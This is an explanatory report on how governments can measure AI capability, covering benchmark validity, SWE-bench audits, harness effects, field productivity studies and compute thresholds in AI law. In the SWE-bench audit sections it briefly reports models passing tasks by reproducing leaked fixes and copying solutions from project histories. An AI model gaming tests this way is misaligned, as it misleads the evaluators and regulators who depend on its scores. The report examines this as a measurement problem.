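# Measuring AI capability for policy: thresholds beyond academic benchmarks

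## What governments need from a measure of AI capability

Measures of AI capability assign a number or grade to what an AI system can do. Computer scientists devised most of them to compare models, but governments now want to use them to decide when a model needs closer scrutiny and what the state should prepare for. The documents of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, the European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST all refer to thresholds of some kind. However, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

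In December 2025 the US Congress created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee inside the Pentagon. According to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), a summary in the AGORA database of AI legislation, the committee must meet quarterly, assess where AI is heading and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes its purpose as preparing the department for advanced AI and for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The committee will therefore need observable evidence to judge how near such systems are.

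### What "automates significant R&D" leaves open

A government preparing for "AI that automates significant R&D" (research and development) could be preparing for any of several systems that appear years apart. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the think tank Institute for Progress, uses "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI to speed up AI research, and "fully automated" for a process that AI systems run from end to end. Both definitions are clear enough, but the first includes a programmer accepting an autocomplete suggestion, while the second requires a laboratory that no longer needs its researchers. Most of what a government wants to know concerns the long stretch between the two.

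The phrase does not specify which tasks count. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code and gathering the data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. Running an experiment can mean starting a program and waiting, or spreading a job over many machines and watching for signs of failure. A system might do one of these activities well and another badly, and Chan and colleagues note that existing tests mostly cover software engineering.

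The word "significant" also leaves the share undefined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models under human direction, suggests that planners revisit their assumptions once AI systems have "substantially automated" more than 50 percent of AI research. Whether AI has passed that threshold can depend on whether research is measured by hours or by activities. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, spending 4 on ideas, 24 on designing and coding experiments, 6 on running them and 6 on analysis. If AI takes over all the design and coding, it has automated 60 percent of the hours but only one of the four activities, or 25 percent.

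Governments also need to know how reliable a system is and how closely people check its work. A system that gets each step of a task right nine times in ten will finish a ten-step project without error only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰), if its errors are independent and nobody corrects them. In practice people often do correct them, but the share of work that is automated doesn't show how much. Two laboratories could report the same share while engineers in one read every change and engineers in the other read none, and a government would want to treat them differently. Chan and colleagues describe a range from AI as a source of hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out the whole process, and they propose that companies keep lists of the actions AI systems may take at each level of human approval.

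The least obvious gap is the baseline year, without which a percentage of automated tasks is almost impossible to interpret. As AI takes over some tasks, people move to others, such as verifying that experiments ran correctly, and the new work joins the total. The automated share could climb towards 100 percent if measured against the tasks of 2022, yet stay modest if measured against the current year's tasks, as long as researchers keep taking on other work. Compilers, for example, do work that programmers once did by hand, and nobody now counts them as automated research.

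More precise wording closes some of these gaps. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has used "AGI" for systems that take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects that last for months. That definition specifies the kind of work, the standard and a duration, but not the level of supervision. Legislators have used looser wording. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar, would, according to its summary, prohibit systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Because the summary doesn't specify which domains or which humans, a developer could not tell from it whether its next model would be legal.

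AI governance has many definitions but few *operational definitions*, which state what observation would show that the thing defined is present. LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* counts 101 definitions for 69 terms. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) argued that shared operational definitions allow comparisons between models and give regulators clear criteria. Policy advice also seems to depend on definitions. Sarma and colleagues describe wargames from 2024 in which participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

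### Capability, use and effect

A precise definition can still define the wrong thing. Whether an AI system can write research code is a question of capability, whether researchers delegate their coding to it is a question of use, and whether AI then improves faster is a question of effects. Policy debate confuses the three, typically by treating a good test result as evidence that an occupation is about to change.

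Sarma and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045. Both may be right, even though they seem to disagree, because one is forecasting a capability and the other an effect. The delay between the two can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. It is uncertain how far this precedent applies to AI, because software spreads much faster than motors and wiring, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own adoption. A company may also keep a capable system off the market for legal or strategic reasons, so outsiders would see no use of a capability that already exists.

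Governments need separate measures of AI's skill at AI research, its use in that research and its effects on progress. Chan and colleagues treat tests of research skill as leading indicators, since good results can indicate that automation is getting closer, though not how far away it is. To measure use, they propose staff surveys, time-tracking software and records of how much AI is involved in major decisions. To measure effects, they propose, among other things, tracking how much less computation developers need each year to reach a fixed level of performance. Heavy use does not guarantee a large effect because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, more automation may be needed just to keep AI research moving at its present pace.

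Which of the three a government should watch depends on the decision it is making. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a security concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it, so security policy has to track capability. Labour policy can respond to effects such as displacement and changes in wages, but only if the government already has the means to respond. Sarma and colleagues argue that support for research and talent should not wait for any such signal.

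Catherine Aiken, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told a US advisory committee that publications, patents, investment and benchmarks were useful indicators but had come to define progress in AI. She also wanted measures of what happens after research, such as inventories of government uses, incident reports and surveys of adoption. She was concerned with American leadership in AI, but a government worried about risk can also be tempted to rely on whatever is easiest to count.

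### From a test to a decision

Nobody observes a capability directly, so every measure of it is a *proxy*, something easy to measure that stands in for something harder. For example, the number of lines of code that AI writes might be a proxy for its contribution to research.

The most common proxy for AI capability is the *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K to illustrate the parts of a benchmark. GSM8K consists of word problems from grade-school mathematics, gives credit for answers that match exactly, and is meant to measure mathematical reasoning over several steps.

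*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers had to measure things like personality that no one can verify directly. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so success on it would not predict how well a model handles larger ones. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report test scores and ability as if they were the same. The OECD adds that benchmark results on their own are unclear to non-experts, and that even researchers do not know how these results relate to work in real situations.

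A score also depends on the *harness*, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. A model that can run its own code and read the error messages will probably fix mistakes that it would leave in if it were limited to a single written answer. Tests become less useful as they reach *saturation*, the point at which top models score so high that the test no longer separates them. This happened to MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects on which many leading models ended up within a few points of one another.

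A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability at which someone ought to act. For example, a government might set one at the ability to give a novice working instructions for a pathogen. Schuett and colleagues included adequate safeguards in the definition they used in their questionnaire, but they warn that others apply the term to the capability alone.

A *trigger* is a threshold that, when crossed, sets off a response chosen in advance. For instance, a law might require a developer to notify a regulator within ten days of a model passing a named test. A *signpost* is an observable event or value that should change a planner's expectations, but it doesn't require a set response. For example, Sarma and colleagues say that AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own would be a reason to revise scenarios with longer timelines. They call this a trigger for reassessment,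 but it is a signpost in the sense used here because it only calls for planners to reconsider their expectations. They also advise caution about automatic trip wires.

### A forecaster, a planner and a regulator

People may want quite different things from a measure of AI capability. A forecaster needs a quantity that someone can check on a stated date. "Will an AI system score above 90 percent on this exam by December?" can be checked this way, unlike "When will AI reach human-level intelligence?", but it is a narrower question. Sarma and colleagues suspect that forecasting platforms produce earlier dates for AGI than expert surveys partly because a target narrow enough to check is also easier to hit.

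Planners can use a less precise measure if it changes early enough. Retraining schemes and portable benefits take years to legislate and set up, so a measure that changes only once displacement has begun comes too late. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that under deep uncertainty, planners have to prepare for the full range of scenarios, not only the most likely one. It reports that Britain's official risk register classes AI as a chronic risk, which leaves the National Capabilities Assessment, a review of 23 national response capabilities, as the only current route to preparing for a sudden AI emergency. Those who run such a review want to know how long they have to build a response, which a leaderboard score doesn't measure.

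Regulators have the strictest needs, because they require a test that a developer can pass or fail and that an outsider can repeat. The 166 experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and public authorities should be able to enforce them. They also recognized the reason for this, which is that a company may underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, and so stay below a threshold. The survey included no direct question about whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues concede that the questions may have implied that they are. The results are therefore better evidence of what a good threshold looks like than of the case for having one.

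These needs conflict. If test questions are public, anyone can repeat the test, but the questions can leak into the data developers use to train their models. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but then everyone else has to trust whoever holds them. A survey asking staff how much AI helps with their research may be useful for planning, but it would not work as a regulatory test because the company facing the obligation would be supplying the answers.

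### Six questions for any measure

The following questions apply to every measure that someone proposes for policy, whichever of the three users it is meant for.

1. *Does it measure the ability in question?* A coding test is weak evidence about the choice of experiments, and a count of users is weak evidence about ability of any kind.

2. *Can an outsider check it?* Anyone with access to a model can rerun a public benchmark. Figures on researchers' time or a company's internal use of computing exist only inside the company, and for some of these Chan and colleagues propose confidential reports to government, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Fist and colleagues consider policymakers poorly equipped to measure the pace of research automation, and think that judging it properly will take more than open letters and companies' private studies.

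3. *Is it comparable across developers?* Two firms may run the same test in different harnesses, or give different meanings to "work done by AI". The resulting numbers can look alike and have little in common.

4. *Does it have room above today's best model?* Without such room a measure cannot register the next advance, which is usually the one a government is worried about.

5. *How much warning does it give?* One way to gain time is to look for what Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) describes as the smaller components that a model needs before it can have a high-impact capability. A model that cannot find its own programming errors, say, is unlikely to run a research project alone. Frequency matters too: if transformative systems arrive in the late 2020s, Sarma and colleagues argue, yearly assessments will be too slow.

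6. *Is any action attached to it?* A threshold may oblige a developer to notify an authority, add safeguards or stop, or it may oblige nobody to do anything. Most of the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed thought that a company which crosses one should say so publicly and inform the main stakeholders. On what else it should do, they did not agree.

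## Benchmark scores: what they show and what they miss

Claims that AI is getting better at engineering and research usually rest on benchmark scores. Existing tests cover coding better than any other part of AI research, and the coding benchmark that developers have quoted most is probably SWE-bench. Its tasks come from real software projects, and auditors have since checked them.

### How a SWE-bench task works

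*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its tasks from 12 popular open-source projects written in Python. On GitHub, which hosts these projects, users report bugs or request features by opening an *issue*, and programmers propose changes to the code by submitting a *pull request*. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that resolved an issue, included tests and had been accepted by the project. They then ran the tests before and after applying each change and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

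The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines, and has to produce a change. A program applies the change and runs tests that the model has not seen. Some check the fix, and others check that nothing else has broken. The model solves the task only if all the tests pass, and its score is the percentage of tasks solved, with nobody reading the code. The original human fixes altered about 33 lines on average, so a typical task is a small repair to a large system.

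In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench. By February 2026 the top score was 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI chose in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 of the originals and removed those with unfair tests or vague descriptions. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the task sets and harnesses differ, but the improvement is still very large for less than three years.

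### What the audits found

The top score on the Verified set then rose only six points in six months, from 74.9 percent, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were at fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems, 27.6 percent of the set, that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these problems. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the issue never mentioned. In one case, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used any other name failed.

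OpenAI found faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks it audited, all of which a model had struggled with. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16 percent, but the 59.4 percent figure is easy to misquote as the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. If nobody could honestly solve the 82 faulty ones, the highest legitimate score would be about 84 percent, and the best model of February 2026 was already within three points of that.

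The audit also found *contamination*, meaning models had seen test material during training. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning referred to a parameter that the software's developers added only in a later version. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the Verified set and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

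That recommendation lasted about five months. The top score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI ran an automated filter over these tasks, and it flagged 286 as suspicious. Human-supervised AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark), while software engineers, five per task, counted 249 (34.1 percent). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation.

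The top score must include some broken tasks. A score of 80.3 percent means about 587 solved tasks, but if 200 are broken, only 531 are sound. The best model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 on the engineers' count. Some of these had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, and copying may explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories. Strict tests lower a score while weak tests and leaked solutions raise it, so no fixed correction will recover a model's real ability.

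OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so a second opinion is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the LessWrong forum, reports an audit of the full set that judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate also counts tasks that are too easy to pass, so the two results are closer than they look. The faults affect more than rankings, because OpenAI uses such scores in deciding whether a model is safe to release.

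### One model, two scores

Even a benchmark with sound tasks can give two very different results for the same model. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's flagship model scored 62.7 percent in one harness and 99.9 percent in another. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published both scores on the same day in September 2026.

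The difference lies mostly in memory. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same bare interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer built for the model. Astra's features preserve its private reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same pattern for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent once it could keep its reasoning and a summary of earlier play.

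Only Astra's 62.7 percent can be compared across companies, because only the Standard harness tests every model under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. The proper comparison is between the two models' Standard scores, 62.7 and 7.8 percent, which is still an eightfold rise.

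Testing models under identical conditions can handicap a model whose developer trained it to rely on its earlier reasoning, and customers normally use the model with that memory switched on. A regulator asking what a deployed system can do should therefore give more weight to the 99.9 percent figure. Because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, neither figure supports a claim about AGI, and ARC Prize makes none.

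### Coding scores and finished software

A SWE-bench task supplies a description of the problem and doesn't require anyone to approve the solution. Paid programming includes writing that description, getting the solution approved, and several other steps, so a higher score won't necessarily bring an equal increase in software output. Two large field studies suggest how much smaller that increase can be.

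*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without usage limits, so the researchers treat its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09.

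Part of that rise would have happened anyway, and the early adopters were already unusually productive. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that using AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average effects of roughly 14 and 18 percent. Neither is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, although He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The size of the effect remains uncertain because the developers chose when to start using AI.

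The difficulty shifted to reviewing code. The load on each reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, which is mildly reassuring, but counting reversals misses slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain. Output rose unevenly, by 44 percent in code repositories started since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. SWE-bench draws on popular projects partly because they tend to be well maintained and well tested, which may not be true of a company's old code.

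The study period included the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which had looked like large advances in reviews and on benchmarks. He and colleagues could not attribute any of the increase to a particular model. When they added an imaginary August 2025 release to their calculation, its apparent effect was as large as those of the real releases.

In the second, much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on who used AI tools. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. Adopting the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of *commits* (saved batches of changes) by 180 percent. It also raised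 the number of projects developers worked on by 50 percent and the number of *releases* (versions published for others to use) by 30 percent.

The contrast between 180 and 30 percent slightly overstates the gap. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for fully autonomous agents, which cannot publish software themselves. Without those agents, the increase in commits is 140 percent. The estimate for releases also rests on a much smaller group, since most developers had published nothing in the weeks before they adopted AI. Even so, a large gap remains, and it is wider when measured by use. The number of new apps rose in most of the four online marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

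Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to bottlenecks, in which human work that AI has not sped up limits what faster coding can achieve. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. A value below 1 means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In the standard form of such a model, if AI supplies an input that accounts for a share *s* of the spending at some stage, even an unlimited supply of that input multiplies the stage's output by at most (1 − *s*)^(−1/3), or about 1.26 when *s* is one half. The limit would rise if AI also took over more of the reviewing and testing.

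The field studies measure use and effects rather than capability, so they don't prove the SWE-bench scores wrong. But a ministry would be badly mistaken to read a jump from 20 to 80 percent on a coding test as a fourfold rise in software output.

### A trial with laboratory novices

Biology has a similar gap, and a mistake there could do more harm. Leading AI models do better than experts on several written tests of laboratory knowledge, which has raised the concern that they could help beginners do dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone on laboratory tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use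 both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

On the main outcome, four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but nine successes are too few to show whether AI raised or lowered the success rate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. An analysis that Hong and colleagues added afterwards, pooling all the tasks, gave a 1.4-fold improvement with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further through the procedures, even when its members did not finish.

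The most plausible reading of the trial seems to be that the models tested, which date from mid-2025, gave novices a modest benefit. The trial is good evidence that a model can score highly on a written test without making a novice competent at lab work. Developers have replaced the mid-2025 models several times since, and people have had another year to learn how to use them, so the trial is poor evidence that the models of late 2026 are safe.

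### From success rates to a capability level

Regulators usually need a capability level rather than a collection of scores. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the security company Irregular, describes a method for finding one. An evaluator sorts tasks by difficulty, runs each several times and plots the model's success rate against difficulty. The curve normally starts near 100 percent and falls towards zero. The evaluator fixes a cut-off success rate beforehand, say 10 percent, and the model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses it.

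The table gives invented results for two models, with straight lines drawn between the points to find the crossings.

| Difficulty | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 60% |
| 2 | 90% | 45% |
| 3 | 55% | 30% |
| 4 | 14% | 14% |
| 5 | 2% | 2% |
| Level at a 10% cut-off | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Level at a 50% cut-off | 3.1 | 1.7 |

At a 10 percent cut-off the two models look identical, although A is far more reliable on ordinary work. Irregular accepts that a single number loses this kind of information. The right cut-off depends on the consequences of failure. An attacker who can try again without being caught may accept a 10 percent success rate, since ten independent attempts would then produce at least one success about 65 percent of the time. A hospital or a research laboratory would want a much higher rate. METR's measure of task length uses the same approach, measuring difficulty by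 the time skilled people need.

A model's level still can't be used to judge how dangerous it is until somebody has worked out what a particular harm requires. Irregular gives the example of an autonomous attack on a large company's network. A model that can only write convincing fraudulent emails is irrelevant to that threat, but the risk changes sharply if it can also break into one machine and move on to others.

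### Why benchmarks remain useful

Benchmarks are still useful to governments because evidence from the field often takes too long to arrive. The laboratory trial took eight weeks of supervised work by 153 people, and its results appeared about six months after the last session. The coding studies needed years of records. By contrast, a benchmark can give a result almost as soon as a new model exists. ARC Prize's runs of Astra cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each, a small sum for a government.

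The scores also carry some information. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects on coding with each generation of tools, and the effects followed the timing of major model launches. This seems at odds with the results of He and colleagues, who could not separate one model's effect from another's, but they studied a single company where AI use was rising steeply throughout.

Saturation is harder to live with. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale in order to follow progress for longer. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the underlying curve, which can be written as

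score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* sets how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. Take a benchmark with *D* = 140 and, for illustration, *a* = 0.2. A model at 130 would score 12 percent, one at 140 would score 50, one at 150 would score 88 and one at 160 would score 98. The last ten points of capability barely register because the benchmark is running out of room. A harder benchmark can take over, and models that have taken both show how far apart the two lie on the scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the result "saturation-proof", which holds only as long as somebody keeps writing harder tests.

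Epoch AI's scale has arbitrary units, set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so the scores don't show that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable. Differences between scores are more meaningful than the scores themselves. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that depends on whether the curve used to build the scale is the right one. Since September 2024, the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year.

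Score gaps are most useful to a ministry when converted into time. At 14 points a year, one point is about 26 days of progress at the frontier, and a model seven points behind the leader is about half a year behind. Small gaps may be noise. For example, Epoch AI puts Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 and OpenAI's o3 at 147.1, but their 90 percent intervals overlap. If frontier scores rose well above that rate for a sustained period, it would be reasonable to bring forward a policy review.

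A rise in the index does not show which new tasks a model can perform. Two models with the same score may differ widely in mathematics and coding, which is one reason Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for particular fields, including cybersecurity. Any contamination or faulty tests in the component benchmarks also affect the index, so a steady trend is weaker evidence than 41 independent measurements would be. A legal trigger at a fixed value such as 170 would be hard to defend, because the value depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes and nobody has established that any useful or dangerous ability begins there.

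## Training compute as a legal threshold

Legislators need a threshold that developers can apply to their own models, and so far they have mostly based it on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single calculation such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The European Union set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), while California and New York chose 10²⁶, ten times as many. Compute is a proxy for what a model can do, so its usefulness to regulators depends on how closely the two remain correlated.

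### Why legislators chose compute

A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, but can get a benchmark score only once there is a model to test. Large training runs occupy thousands of expensive chips for months, so companies plan them in detail. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, this planning is the basis for the expectation, in the recitals of the EU's AI Act, that a developer will know in advance that its model will cross the threshold.

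Compute is also a single number that outsiders can check. *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, a research note Bas wrote during the negotiations over the AI Act, suggested that auditors compare a developer's claimed compute with its budget and logs of chip use. Few companies make the most advanced chips or rent them out in large numbers, so a regulator would have few suppliers to question.

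A legal threshold based on training compute makes sense only if compute is related to ability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study written for the European Commission's research service, shows that among 231 language models, those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting text. The link is weaker for average benchmark performance, and compute is an unreliable guide to performance on any individual task. A regulator concerned about a specific danger, such as help with pathogens, therefore learns little from training compute alone.

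The threshold also excludes most small developers. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million, which is more than most university departments can afford.

### What crossing the line requires

| Law | Line | Main duties of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
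| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report on release and report critical safety incidents; with annual revenue above $500 million, also publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ operations | With annual revenue above $500 million, publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents |

None of the three laws requires a developer to ask permission before training a large model. The American laws, unlike the AI Act, add a revenue test, so a small company that trained a model above the compute threshold would have lighter duties than a large one.

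Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, official text as consolidated in July 2026), a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It then counts as a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model reaches the threshold or when the developer learns that it will.

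A developer can contest the presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the developer must show, from the model's capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the number of users.

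The EU also has a much lower threshold. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose only if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP. Developers of models between the two thresholds have lighter duties, mainly concerning documentation and copyright.

### How to count the operations

The usual estimate needs only two figures. *Parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and *tokens* are the short pieces of text it learns from. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many. This makes six operations per parameter for every token, so

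compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (16.7 × 10¹²), or about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost exactly the European threshold. The formula leaves out some operations, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6 percent less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ that Erben and colleagues get from a more detailed calculation.

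Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count toward training compute. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time, would use just 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the same 16.7 trillion tokens. It would fall below the threshold despite being ten times the size of the first model.

The second method starts from the hardware and multiplies four figures: the number of chips, the peak speed of each, the training time and the share of peak speed achieved. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 percent of peak speed, which is within the normal range, such a cluster performs 10²⁵ FLOP in about 18 days. The 100,000 H100s that xAI had assembled by July 2024 would take less than three days.

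Neither method is exact, and the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average for the models where Erben and colleagues could apply both. They propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If one method gave 0.8 × 10²⁵ and the other 1.12 × 10²⁵, the mean would be 0.95 × 10²⁵ and the presumption would not apply. An error of this size matters only for models near the threshold, but some developers will surely aim to stay just below it.

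Deciding which operations to count is harder. The AI Act refers to "cumulative" compute, and a recital includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by another AI model. Erben and colleagues would exclude most of this compute because developers can reuse the data for other models, and an auditor can hardly tell which model produced it. They acknowledge that the recital supports including it.

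Combining models raises a similar problem. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each and merges them into one larger system. Adding up the compute gives 10²⁶ FLOP, while counting only the largest component gives 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues prefer to count only the largest component because combining models tends to add less ability than the total suggests, but they accept that a developer could use this rule to hide compute.

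Checking that nobody has left out an entire training run is even harder. Cloud companies could tell a regulator who rented enough chips for one, but about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe. Some developers also own their chips, so the regulator has no independent supplier to ask.

### A fixed line drifts in two directions

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, through better training methods and data. These gains in *algorithmic efficiency* gradually make a fixed compute threshold less effective. If efficiency triples each year, an ability that once required 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years. If it improves sixfold each year, the ability needs about 2.8 × 10²³, which is not far above the EU's lower threshold for counting as a general-purpose model.

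Nobody knows precisely how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. Bas cites research from around 2023 finding that the compute needed for a given level of language modelling performance halved every 5 to 13 months. Over two years, it would fall by a factor of between 3.6 and 28, which is a very wide range for setting a legal threshold. Better estimates for the largest models would require training many of them in slightly different ways, which Erben and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive.

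The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title as the study by Erben and colleagues. A threshold that once covered only the most advanced models therefore comes to include many ordinary ones. Of the nine large models that Bas listed during the negotiations, only GPT-4 was above 10²⁵ FLOP, at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵. By April 2026, tens of models were expected to cross that threshold within months, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

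A regulator who wants to update the threshold therefore has to decide what it is for. If efficiency triples annually, the threshold would have to fall to 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years to keep covering the same abilities. If training runs grow fourfold annually, it would have to rise to 1.6 × 10²⁶ over the same period, a figure 144 times as high, to keep covering only the largest models.

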